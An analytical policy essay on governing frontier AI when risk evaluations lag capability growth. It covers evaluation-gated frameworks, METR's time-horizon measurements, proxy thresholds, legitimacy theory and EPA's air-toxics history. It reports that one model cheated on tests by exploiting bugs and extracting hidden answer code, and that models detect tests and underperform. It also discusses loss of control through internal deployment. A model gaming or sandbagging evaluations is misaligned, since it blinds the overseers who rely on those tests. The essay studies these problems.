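# Governing AI when risk evaluation cannot keep up

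## How AI rules depend on risk evaluation, and what a permanent lag means

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and company policies that shape how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns general-purpose models, which learn from very large amounts of data and can then write software, answer scientific questions or operate a computer for a user. The same abilities could help someone break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon, and some researchers worry that later models will act in ways their developers cannot stop. Developers do not program these abilities in one by one and cannot reliably predict which ones a new model will have, so they test it to find out.

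Risk evaluation is testing and analysis meant to establish what harm a model could cause. It ranges from automated question sets to long attempts by experts to make a model misbehave. Much of AI governance relies on the results. Companies promise stronger safeguards once tests show that a model is dangerous, and lawmakers have begun to write testing into rules. These promises and rules depend on the results arriving while someone can still act on them.

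### How an evaluation-gated rule works

An evaluation-gated rule imposes duties only when an evaluation shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Voluntary rules of this kind are common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A key part of these frameworks is the "if-then commitment", under which a company applies a stated protection if a model reaches a stated capability.

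The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a typical example. It tracks three dangers: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to do the research that produces better models. It then sets two thresholds. A model counts as "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and as "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI then tests its models. If the results put a model at High, OpenAI must have security controls and safeguards in place. If they put it at Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard.

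Rules that impose duties only when someone finds a danger in a model are appealing because they leave other models unburdened. But these rules depend on the tests. If a test misses a dangerous capability, no new duty begins, just as when a test correctly finds none. Several developers have applied stronger safeguards as a precaution when they could not rule danger out, though the basic form of the rule requires a positive finding.

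Four things can make that finding late. Testers can run out of tasks hard enough to measure a model. They can have the right tasks and still fail to draw out what the model can do. Users can make the model more capable after testing ends. And institutions can be slow to obtain a result or to act on it.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely cited measure of how hard a task a model can finish on its own. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating a task's human duration to the model's chance of success. The duration at which the curve passes 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures difficulty by how long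 the work takes people, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only a fraction of that time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the plot that METR maintained until November 2026.

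A scale like this needs many tasks longer than the horizon it measures, and METR had few. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, announced in January, had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In a March note on its uncertainty, METR (2026) explained that no task ran past 30 hours and that the choice of tasks alone often produced an error of a factor of two in either direction. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

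Longer tasks followed on 20 November, a little over six months after the notice. If horizons double every four months, they roughly triple in that time. The new tasks did not settle the matter, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) indicate in the title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Part of the problem is that METR can confirm by observation that a task takes a week only if someone spends a week doing it. The alternative is to rely on expert estimates.

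Other evaluators have had the same problem as METR. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists several popular benchmarks whose makers had to release successors within two years, and notes that models are already approaching the limits of the new versions.

### Tests that miss what a model can do

A hard enough task helps only if the tester gets the model to try it properly. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that a success proves a model has a capability, so tests can set a lower bound, but a failure may only mean that the tester used the model badly. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of one class of software flaw on a security benchmark. Researchers at Project Naptime then gave the same model a different scaffold,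 the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its working steps, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Anyone who had set safeguards by the first figure would have greatly underestimated the model, with no sign of the error in the first test.

Newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that this has become more common, as has exploiting loopholes in evaluations. They also report experiments in which models underperformed when tested. In July 2026 the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, described such behaviour as a major practical challenge to safety testing (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

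METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR could treat these attempts in three ways, and the result depended on which one it chose.

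| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR considered none of them robust. It still concluded that the model did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and a forecast from the long-term trend in past models' capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but the horizon test, which METR had set out to use, could not support it.

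Tests can also overstate a model's abilities. Developers can train for anything that testers can specify precisely, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, so a model can score well without having the underlying skill. Bengio, Clare and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. A regulator who knows only the score cannot tell whether it overstates or understates the model's abilities.

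### Capability that arrives after the test

Even a perfect test describes a model only as it was on the day of the test. In the position paper *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that a growing share of progress comes from "non-model gains", which are improvements that do not come from training the base model. They describe three kinds.

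Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs, for instance by letting it reason for longer or combine many attempts. With one such technique, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes.

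Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, scaffolds, or several copies working together. Google's Big Sleep, which joins a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Attackers can build these systems too, as a Chinese state-sponsored group did in autumn 2025 with a complex scaffold on Anthropic's Claude Code. Building a scaffold costs far less than training a model, and once someone publishes the design, anyone can copy it.

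Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have, such as classified data on software flaws or pathogens. It concerns few actors, mostly governments. Goemans and colleagues admit that its size is very hard to estimate, because the testers by definition lack the asset.

When a rule depends on evaluation, a "below threshold" result can become outdated even if the model itself hasn't changed. Goemans and colleagues raise the obvious objection that the base model still limits what anyone can add to it, since the best demonstrations of systems gain used models at or near the frontier. They reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach dangerous results even if the ceiling does not rise. That seems right, but it doesn't mean that tests before release no longer matter, and they don't claim that it does. They want other forms of oversight added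 to model testing, and they want developers to re-test released models as new techniques appear.

### Institutions that act slowly

Evaluation results have to reach someone with the authority to use them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues observe that the best systems improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Developers also hold most of the relevant information. OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information.

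METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 had unusually good access but still came late. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing part of the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who compared the report with Anthropic's own safety policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.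 This is one researcher's reading and the estimate is very uncertain, but if she is right, outsiders learned of the crossing after it had happened.

### When a result is late

Let *T* be the time from when a testable version of a model exists until a reliable result reaches the person who has to decide. Let *W* be the time from the same moment until that person can no longer change course without unacceptable losses. The result is late when *T* is greater than *W*, so a slow result can still be on time if *W* is long enough. Permanent lag means that reliable results are regularly too late for the decisions they were meant to inform.

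*W* depends heavily on the decision. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back, so the window closes on the day of release. If it keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, it can add safeguards or withdraw the model later, so the window stays open until serious harm occurs. The window may be shortest for internal use. Barnett and Thiergart note that training a misaligned model (one whose aims conflict with its developer's) and using it inside the company could lead to a loss of control, in which case even the fastest test after training would come too late.

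*T* depends on what counts as "reliable". METR says that a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, which would fit into many release schedules. But its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced numbers that METR would not endorse, so *T* had not yet ended. How reliable a result must be depends on where the threshold lies. An error of a factor of two doesn't matter when a model is ten times below the threshold, but it makes the result useless when the model is close to the threshold, where the rule most depends on an accurate result.

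### Whether the lag will last

This shows only that results have been late in 2026. The argument that they will keep being late depends on four premises, and each is open to a serious objection.

A permanent lag requires capabilities to keep growing quickly compared with the time it takes to build tests. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, denies that they will. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is far messier than benchmark tasks and that models complete much shorter stretches of it. By his account, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems finish 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. METR's November update gives him some support, since models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. If Naam is right, evaluators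 have more time than the charts suggest, though perhaps not where they need it, such as in testing for cyberattack capabilities. A cyberattack is closer to a benchmark task than most office work is, because an exploit either works or fails and a machine can check which. Models could therefore improve quickly at cyberattacks even if they improve slowly at messy work.

A second requirement is that good tests continue to need scarce human judgement. This would no longer hold if AI took over the testing and tests improved as fast as models do. METR already uses language models to help flag suspected cheating, with human reviewers checking the flagged runs. But in METR's November update, models had to invent new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Given the pace of change, that result may soon be out of date. The harder problem is that a model with the judgement to design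 good evaluations could probably also help design better models, which would speed up development as well as testing. Human overseers would also have to trust the automated tester. The *Singapore Consensus* records that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and warns that people may struggle to verify this oversight.

The argument assumes that larger budgets would not close the gap, which looks like its weakest point. METR says limited capacity makes it skip models, and its tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as unmeasured. Kapoor and colleagues argue for "open-world" evaluations, in which an agent attempts one long, messy, real task and experts study what it did. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, at a total cost of about $1,000,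 and they regard the result as early warning of a capability that may soon be widespread. A larger experiment by Anthropic, in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, cost about $20,000. A thousand experiments at that price would cost $20 million, while developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions. So a great deal of useful testing is affordable, but nobody is doing it. It is less clear that more money would produce an upper bound on capability, or a test that a model cannot recognise as a test.

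The last premise is that decisions will not wait for results. The natural answer is staged release, in which a developer gives a new model to a small group, watches what happens, and widens access step by step. This lengthens *W* without changing *T*. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes how Anthropic did something similar with Mythos. After the company discovered that the model could find severe vulnerabilities in all major browsers and operating systems, it gave the unreleased model to several organisations so that they could secure their software. Staged release is a good answer for models that stay on a developer's own servers. It does less for open-weight models, because the last stage is irreversible, and nothing for risks that arise inside the company before the first stage. Developers that stage their releases also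 lose market share if competitors do not do the same, so somebody may have to require it.

On balance, the argument is strong for open-weight releases and for a developer's internal use of its own models. It is much less certain for hosted models, because well-funded testing combined with slow release could plausibly bring *T* below *W* often enough to matter.

### The case for waiting

Some people conclude instead that policymakers should improve the evidence first and delay binding rules until it can support them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma", and their report recommends neither course. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

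The case for waiting to regulate is stronger than people often acknowledge. Rules are hard to remove once companies and agencies have organised around them, and some early ones are already becoming outdated. Thresholds based on training compute, for example, miss the gains from using more compute when a model is run. Specialists also disagree about what good practice is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, and adds that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often fit badly with established risk management or may even undermine it. A legislature that made those practices compulsory now could write a mistake into law that would be hard to undo.

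Spending on evaluation brings benefits under almost any policy. The article on the OECD's site expects better evaluation to raise trust in AI, reduce the cost of operating across borders and allow faster and more confident policy decisions. It does not itself call for delaying regulation. Governments have made a start. Eleven jurisdictions have followed Britain and the United States in setting up institutes that test models, and in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for government testing of frontier models.

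Whether it makes sense to wait for evidence depends on what the evidence is about. Knowledge of which safeguards hold up, or how real incidents unfold, accumulates from one generation of models to the next, so a legislature that waits two years for it will probably write a better law. But if the lag is permanent, knowledge of what a particular model can do will always come after someone has made the decision about that model, and a policy of waiting for it has no end date. Goemans and colleagues concede that not all of their own proposals are ready for use, but they warn that waiting until model testing has demonstrably failed could leave nothing prepared to replace it. Governments can also fund evaluation while they adopt rules that do not depend on its results.

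The following sections assume that evaluation will permanently lag, and the designs in them are meant for that case. Nothing here proves the assumption, and it may turn out to be false for hosted models. If evaluation does catch up, evaluation-gated rules will often be the better choice, because they spare models that good tests have shown to be harmless.

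## What precision and legitimacy mean, and how to measure their loss

If reliable evaluation results come too late for decisions about particular models, a government that still wants rules has to base them on something it can observe in time, such as the computing power used in training, the size of the company, or the broad class a model belongs to. These are easier to observe than risk, but a rule based on any of them will sometimes wrongly include or exclude a model. Such errors make the rule less precise and can also make it less legitimate.

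### Two ways for a rule to be wrong

Precision is how closely the cases a rule burdens match the cases that are dangerous. A rule loses it through over-inclusion, which means burdening what is harmless, and through under-inclusion, which means missing what is dangerous. (Statisticians use "precision" more narrowly, for the share of flagged cases that are true positives.)

Legal theorists worked on this problem long before AI. Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it fits badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen exists because only responsible people should drive, but it keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. On Schauer's account, it is still a rule because a police officer may not set it aside for a careful fifteen-year-old. If the officer could, the age limit would be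 only a rule of thumb.

Lawyers contrast rules, such as "drive no faster than 55 miles an hour", with standards, such as "drive safely". Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards. How finely a law distinguishes between cases is a separate matter, as Kaplow (2012) explains in *General Characteristics of Rules*. A rule can contain hundreds of fine distinctions. A permanent lag in risk evaluation blocks only some kinds of detail. Nobody can supply reliable detail about a particular model's danger at the moment of decision, but lawmakers can still write in any distinction that rests on facts they can observe early, and courts can still look closely at a model after it has done harm.

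Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, examines the American rule that retired airline pilots at sixty. Suppose the aim is to retire pilots once the expected cost of their accidents exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. Diver compares three wordings. The first bars anyone over sixty, the second bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", and the third uses long tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. The age limit is the clearest, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some unsafe ones flying. The "unreasonable risk" wording seems closest to the aim, but people will interpret it in different ways. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are hard to use.

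A rule that depends on evaluation results is like the tables, because it can be very accurate if someone fills in the measurements in time. A threshold based on training compute is like the age limit.

### Why a crude rule can still be the better choice

Diver argues that clear, simple rules suit agencies with many disputes to process, and that policymakers should prefer flexible or intricate rules where misclassification does especially great harm. Both points favor flexible or intricate rules for advanced AI, because there are few models and a mistake about one could do great harm in either direction. But an intricate rule is more precise only if officials have the information to apply it. Without the medical readings, officials could not use Diver's tables to sort anyone, and the age limit would be the best rule available. A permanent lag in risk evaluation puts AI regulators in roughly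 that position.

Officials who have information still make mistakes with it. Schauer thinks it is not wrong to prefer a procedure that produces six mistakes in a thousand decisions to one that produces ten, even though some of the six will look silly and an official on the spot could have avoided them. An official with the power to avoid those six would also override the rule in cases where it was right, and people tend to overestimate their own judgement. The risk is high when the evidence is ambiguous. For example, an official who was free to choose among METR's conflicting estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol could have justified almost any decision.

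A clear rule is also cheaper to follow and enforce. Pilots subject to an age limit know when they will reach it, and a company that knows the trigger before it starts training a model can plan for it. Diver warns that these savings shrink if the rule is so arbitrary that companies constantly petition for exceptions.

Schauer says that whether crude rules work better depends on the officials and the setting. He weighs mistakes by their harm as well as their frequency, so ten small errors may be better than six disasters. Regulators in other fields have sometimes done well with crude rules. Whether AI regulators would do so too depends on how large the two kinds of error are and how long evaluation takes.

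### A break-even model

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Companies release 20 new models, 4 of them dangerous. Each dangerous model does 10 units of harm a month for 8 months unless someone applies safeguards, which stop the harm completely. A needless burden on a harmless model counts as 15 units of harm.

A proxy rule takes effect as soon as the models appear. It covers 3 of the 4 dangerous models and 7 of the 16 harmless ones. The needless burdens come to 7 × 15 = 105 units, and the dangerous model that the rule misses does 1 × 10 × 8 = 80 units of harm, so the total is 185.

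The alternative is a perfect evaluation that takes *d* months. It burdens no harmless model, but all four dangerous models do harm until the results arrive, for a total of 4 × 10 × *d*. This equals the crude rule's total of 185 when *d* is about 4.6 months, so evaluation is the better choice only if it is faster than that. At 8 months the evaluation prevents nothing, because the harm has already happened, and its total is 320, the same as with no rule.

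Writing *b* for the burden and *h* for the monthly harm shows where the 4.6 months come from:

break-even delay = (7*b* + 8*h*) / 4*h* = 1.75 × (*b*/*h*) + 2

The first term comes from over-inclusion and shrinks as harm grows relative to the burden. The 2 months come from under-inclusion and stay the same however large the harm is, because leaving one of the four dangerous models alone for eight months does as much harm as leaving all four alone for two.

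The answer depends heavily on the numbers. The table adds the option of putting safeguards on all 20 models at once.

| Assumption | Cost of proxy rule | Cost of safeguards on all 20 | Cost of no rule | Delay at which evaluation becomes worse than the proxy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting numbers | 185 | 240 | 320 | 4.6 months |
| Catastrophic harm (1,000 a month) | 8,105 | 240 | 32,000 | 2.0 months |
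| Heavy burden (40 per harmless model) | 360 | 640 | 320 | never |
| Light burden (5 per harmless model) | 115 | 80 | 320 | 2.9 months |

When the potential harm is catastrophic, missing even one dangerous model is intolerable, so there is a strong case for covering every model. An evaluation would have to finish in less than two days to do better than that. The proxy acts at once but can miss dangerous models, so it beats evaluation only when evaluation takes more than two months. When the burden is heavy, the proxy rule does more damage than having no rule, while a slow evaluation at worst achieves nothing.

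The model favors evaluation by assuming that it makes no mistakes. If evaluation missed one dangerous AI model, as the proxy does, the break-even delay would fall to 3.5 months. The model also assumes that harm builds up steadily and that someone can stop it at any time. Neither assumption holds for an AI model with published weights that contributes to one large attack. But the model also favors the proxy, because it ignores companies that redesign their AI models to stay outside the rule.

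Governments can also apply the proxy rule first and evaluate later. With a five-month delay, this combination costs 105 + 10 × 5 = 155, compared with 185 for the proxy alone and 200 for evaluation alone. The late evaluation is still worth having because it eventually finds the model that the proxy missed.

A larger difficulty is that the numbers required for the model are hard to get while evaluation lags. A regulator can count the ten AI models that its rule covers, but it can't learn that three are dangerous and seven harmless without the evaluation whose lateness led it to use a proxy. It can estimate the rule's burden, but mostly from companies that have a reason to exaggerate. Late results help somewhat, because the regulator can use them to check how well last year's trigger separated dangerous models from harmless ones. That check is useful for next year only if the link between the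 trigger and the danger stays the same.

It is easier, and takes less information, to ask whether a group of models contains enough dangerous ones to justify covering it. In the example, safeguarding a dangerous model saves 80 units and burdening a harmless one loses 15, so covering the group makes sense if more than 15/95 of its models, or about 16%, are dangerous. People who disagree about whether the share is 30% or 60% can still agree that the group should be covered. With catastrophic harm, the required share drops below 0.2% and the method becomes much less helpful. Almost nobody could show that a group falls below that threshold, so anyone who assumes a large enough harm can justify restricting nearly anything. The argument then depends on how credible the assumed harm is.

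### Legitimacy in three parts

The model adds up losses without regard to who bears them. The developers of seven harmless models bear a burden because of the danger other models pose, and they can fairly ask why they should accept it. A rule is legitimate if those bound by it have good reason to accept it, judged by who made it, how it is applied and what it achieves.

The three parts of legitimacy come from political science. *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (Scharpf, 2003) distinguishes input-oriented arguments for legitimacy, based on people's say in a decision, from output-oriented arguments, based on its results. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added "throughput", the quality of the process between input and output. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) assesses throughput by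 how accountable, transparent, inclusive and open the process is. It also requires fairness, which means enforcing rules so that they apply "equally and appropriately to all".

These ideas come from work on the European Union and its citizens, but they also apply to AI. Input legitimacy depends on who chose the rule, and whether the companies it binds and the public it protects had a say in it. Throughput legitimacy depends on whether officials publish their criteria and reasons, treat similar companies alike and answer for their mistakes. Output legitimacy depends on whether the rule reduces harm at a reasonable cost.

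Scholars often assume that input and output can compensate for each other, so that good results excuse low participation and vice versa. Schmidt and Wood argue that throughput doesn't work this way, because bad procedure can discredit a policy that works but good procedure can't rescue one that fails. They add that procedure is indispensable where results are hard to judge in the short term. This is the normal situation when risk evaluation permanently lags behind AI, since nobody can show promptly that a rule is preventing harm. Fair procedure then has to support the rule until evidence about its results arrives, although it can't do so forever.

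Proportionality requires a duty to be no heavier than its purpose needs. This matters more as rules become less precise, because a light duty does little damage when it is applied to the wrong company. In the model, cutting the burden from 15 to 5 units lowers the cost of the proxy rule from 185 to 115 without making the rule more precise. A regulator that can only roughly identify dangerous models therefore has a much stronger case for requiring a report than for imposing a ban.

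The other requirement is a right to contest a classification. Diver describes a 1969 case in which a federal appeals court ordered the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, to consider requests to waive one of its fixed rules. The Supreme Court has declined to make such waivers a universal requirement. A natural way to provide the right is a rebuttable presumption, under which a classification applies automatically unless the company proves it wrong.

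A permanent lag makes that proof hard to give, because a company that wants to show its model is harmless needs an evaluation that nobody can deliver in time. The company's right to object may therefore be of very little use if it must prove harmlessness, but if the regulator must prove danger, the rule becomes evaluation-gated again. A more workable right would cover facts that people can establish early: how much compute the company used, whether the model belongs to the regulated class, or whether a cheaper safeguard would give the same protection.

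### How imprecision affects legitimacy

An over-inclusive rule may apply equally to everyone, but it does so inappropriately because it treats a harmless model as dangerous. An under-inclusive rule leaves the public exposed and gives exempt companies an advantage over competitors that may be no more dangerous. Scharpf treats legitimacy as a relationship, tied to whether people go along with a policy or resist it. Both failures can therefore get worse over time. Companies that regard a trigger as arbitrary have less reason to respect its purpose and will look for ways around it, and the trigger becomes less precise as they find them.

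Even so, a crude public rule can be more legitimate than expert judgement. Anyone can check whether a pilot has turned sixty. Diver notes that clear rules help to secure equal treatment by separating the outcome from the person who decides it. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, similarly said that it generally favoured precision in agency rules, by which it meant clear wording more than a close fit with the aim (ACUS 1983). Clear rules also keep decisions with the people who wrote them. Schauer (1991) defends rules as devices for allocating power among decision-makers. A legislature that sets a numerical threshold makes the main decision itself, in public, instead of leaving it to a panel told to restrict "dangerous" models.

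*An Administrative Jurisprudence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, derives five demands on government agencies from the rule of law: authorisation, notice, justification, coherence and procedural fairness. These demands are useful for comparing a published threshold with a panel that judges each model on confidential tests. The threshold does well on notice, since companies know in advance where they stand. The panel does badly on notice and may also struggle to justify its decisions in public. If it relied on companies for evidence, they might not let it publish much of what they provided, as happened with METR's report on Anthropic.

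Crude rules do worse on justification. It is hard to explain why a threshold is set at one number rather than a slightly lower one, and the companies that advised on the number may have chosen one that suits them. Case-by-case judgement at least gives people a chance to be heard, and Schauer grants that it can include voices that existing rules exclude. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, argues that AI regulation is so complex and contested that open deliberation suits it better than a purely technical approach. This supports consulting widely on what a rule should be, but it doesn't show that officials should judge each model case by case.

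The strongest reason to accept expert discretion is that experts can see dangers that a crude rule misses. But if risk evaluation never catches up, experts will often see those dangers too late, so companies would be accepting unpredictable decisions in return for very little extra accuracy.

### Four test cases

Nobody can count a rule's errors in time, so it helps to test the rule on hypothetical models whose level of danger we stipulate. Four such cases cover the main ways AI rules without evaluation can go wrong, and they apply to every design discussed below.

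The large harmless model comes from a company that spends heavily on computing power. It translates and summarises documents very well and has no dangerous abilities, so every safeguard on it is a needless burden. This case tests how badly a rule over-includes, how heavy the misplaced duty is, and whether the company can realistically get out of it.

A little-known team trains the small dangerous model cheaply on specialist biological data, and the model can help someone make a pathogen. A rule based on size will miss it. An official who finds out may want to stretch the rule to cover it, which raises the question of whether the official has the authority to do so. Schauer compares letting a guide dog into a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule to using the same rule to keep out bears and pigs. An official seems to claim less power by making an exception than by extending the rule, though Schauer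 warns that this depends on which kind of official error one fears more. It may therefore be easier to exempt the large harmless model than to cover the small dangerous one.

The model made stronger after release is harmless at first. A year later, outsiders publish a scaffold that enables it to find and exploit serious software flaws. Its training compute and developer have not changed, so a rule that classified it once, on those facts, now misclassifies it. A rule that reclassifies it has to place the new duty on someone, but the original developer may have done nothing wrong, the outsiders may be anonymous, and there may be thousands of users.

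The model used only inside its developer carries out AI research and can act in ways its developers cannot stop. Rules triggered by release or sale never apply to it, and rules with a broader trigger still depend on the regulator learning that the model exists. Only the company can then weigh the risk, while the people an accident would harm have no say in the decision and may not know that anyone is making it.

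## Earlier cases of regulating before the risk was measured

Long before AI, lawmakers had to regulate dangers they could not measure well, for example when they wrote nuclear liability law. Two other cases show how crude rules perform. The United States spent twenty years trying to assess the risk of each toxic air pollutant before regulating it, then switched to requiring good controls first. International bank regulators instead tried to measure risk ever more finely, until the financial crisis of 2007–2009 led them to add a much simpler rule.

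### Twenty years of assessing risk first

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate hazardous air pollutants, which can cause cancer, birth defects and other serious illness. EPA regulated them one substance at a time. After listing a substance as hazardous, it had about six months to propose an emission limit and another six to finalize it. The limit had to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". By 1990 EPA had listed eight substances and set limits for seven.

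*Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992) explains why so little happened. The deadlines presupposed good data on exposure and harm, which EPA often lacked. EPA generally assumed that no dose of a carcinogen is safe, so the only limit with an ample margin of safety seemed to be zero, which no head of the agency wanted to impose. Companies were likely to challenge any strict limit in court, so EPA prepared with increasingly elaborate studies that took longer than the deadlines allowed. When EPA considered cost in setting a standard for vinyl chloride, an environmental group sued. The court let EPA consider cost, but only after it had set an acceptable level of risk from health evidence alone, and left EPA to define "acceptable".

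EPA also put off listing substances, because listing one set a deadline and led towards a limit that might be impossible to meet. An evaluation-gated rule for AI could have the same weakness. If a finding of danger means that a company must stop work, both the company and its regulator have a reason to delay the finding by continuing to study the risk.

### Controls first, risk later

In 1990 Congress wrote a list of 189 pollutants into the law. The list began as 224 candidates that a Senate committee had drawn from three existing databases in 1987. EPA then removed those with low toxicity and low exposure and added several others. The evidence behind the list was enough to show that a substance was worth controlling, but not how many people it harmed.

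Anyone can ask EPA to take a substance off the list, but EPA may do so only if adequate data show that the substance is not reasonably likely to cause harm. The listing therefore works as a rebuttable presumption. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) counts only four removals since 1990 and one addition. Removals may be rare because the list was accurate, or because the burden of proof was too heavy for most challengers.

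EPA then had to set a standard for each category of industrial plant based on the performance of the best controls in use, without first measuring the risk. The law calls this technology-based standard "maximum achievable control technology". EPA chooses the largest reduction in emissions it considers achievable, taking cost into account, but the standard can't be weaker than a minimum known as the floor. For new plants, the floor is the performance of the best-controlled similar plant. For existing plants, it is the average performance of the best 12%, or of the best five if the category has fewer than 30 plants.

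Suppose 50 factories make the same product, and the cleanest six, or 12%, emit 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 kilograms of a pollutant for every tonne they make. An existing factory may emit no more than the average of those six, 3 kilograms per tonne, and a new one no more than the lowest, 2 kilograms. To set these limits, EPA has to measure the factories' emissions, but it doesn't have to know how many people the pollutant makes ill.

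The programme also uses a proxy for risk, the weight of a source's emissions. The strict standards apply to "major sources", which emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several together. EPA can choose a looser standard for smaller sources. Weight is easy to check, but ten tons of a potent carcinogen is much more dangerous than ten tons of a mild irritant.

The threshold led to a long dispute about whether a plant could leave the strict regime by cutting its emissions. EPA prohibited this from 1995, allowed it from 2018, and in 2024 prohibited it again for sources of seven especially persistent pollutants. Congress repealed the 2024 restriction in 2025. Supporters of the repeal said it would reward plants for cutting emissions, while opponents feared that plants would relax their controls after leaving the regime. Any AI rule with a size threshold will raise the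 same question.

Congress expected EPA to be late, so it added a penalty known as the "hammer". If EPA was more than 18 months late in issuing the standard for a category of plants, those plants had to apply to their state for permits, and the state had to set a standard for each plant.

### What the 1990 law achieved

The Congressional Research Service's *Air Toxics* reports that by 22 July 2002 EPA had issued final standards for 87 categories of plant. Another 46 were still waiting, although the last deadline had passed in November 2000. EPA had missed the first deadline too. Congress wanted 40 categories finished by November 1992, but the first standards appeared in September 1993. Still, EPA was working much faster than before, when it had regulated only 7 substances, though counts of substances and categories of plant are not directly comparable. Wichers and colleagues' 1992 warning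 that the new programme might prove no more effective than the old one was too pessimistic, at least about output.

The hammer worked less well. When it was due to take effect in May 2002, EPA had missed the deadline for 56 categories, and an estimated 84,000 facilities would have needed individual standards. Businesses estimated that setting these would cost $10,000 to $50,000 per facility, or $840 million to $4.2 billion in total. EPA was spending $17 million a year on the whole standards programme. It gave the facilities two more years to submit the detailed part of their applications, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued. EPA had good reason to soften the hammer, which would have punished companies and states for EPA's own delay. The estimates show why regulators like uniform standards, since judging every plant separately would have cost many times more.

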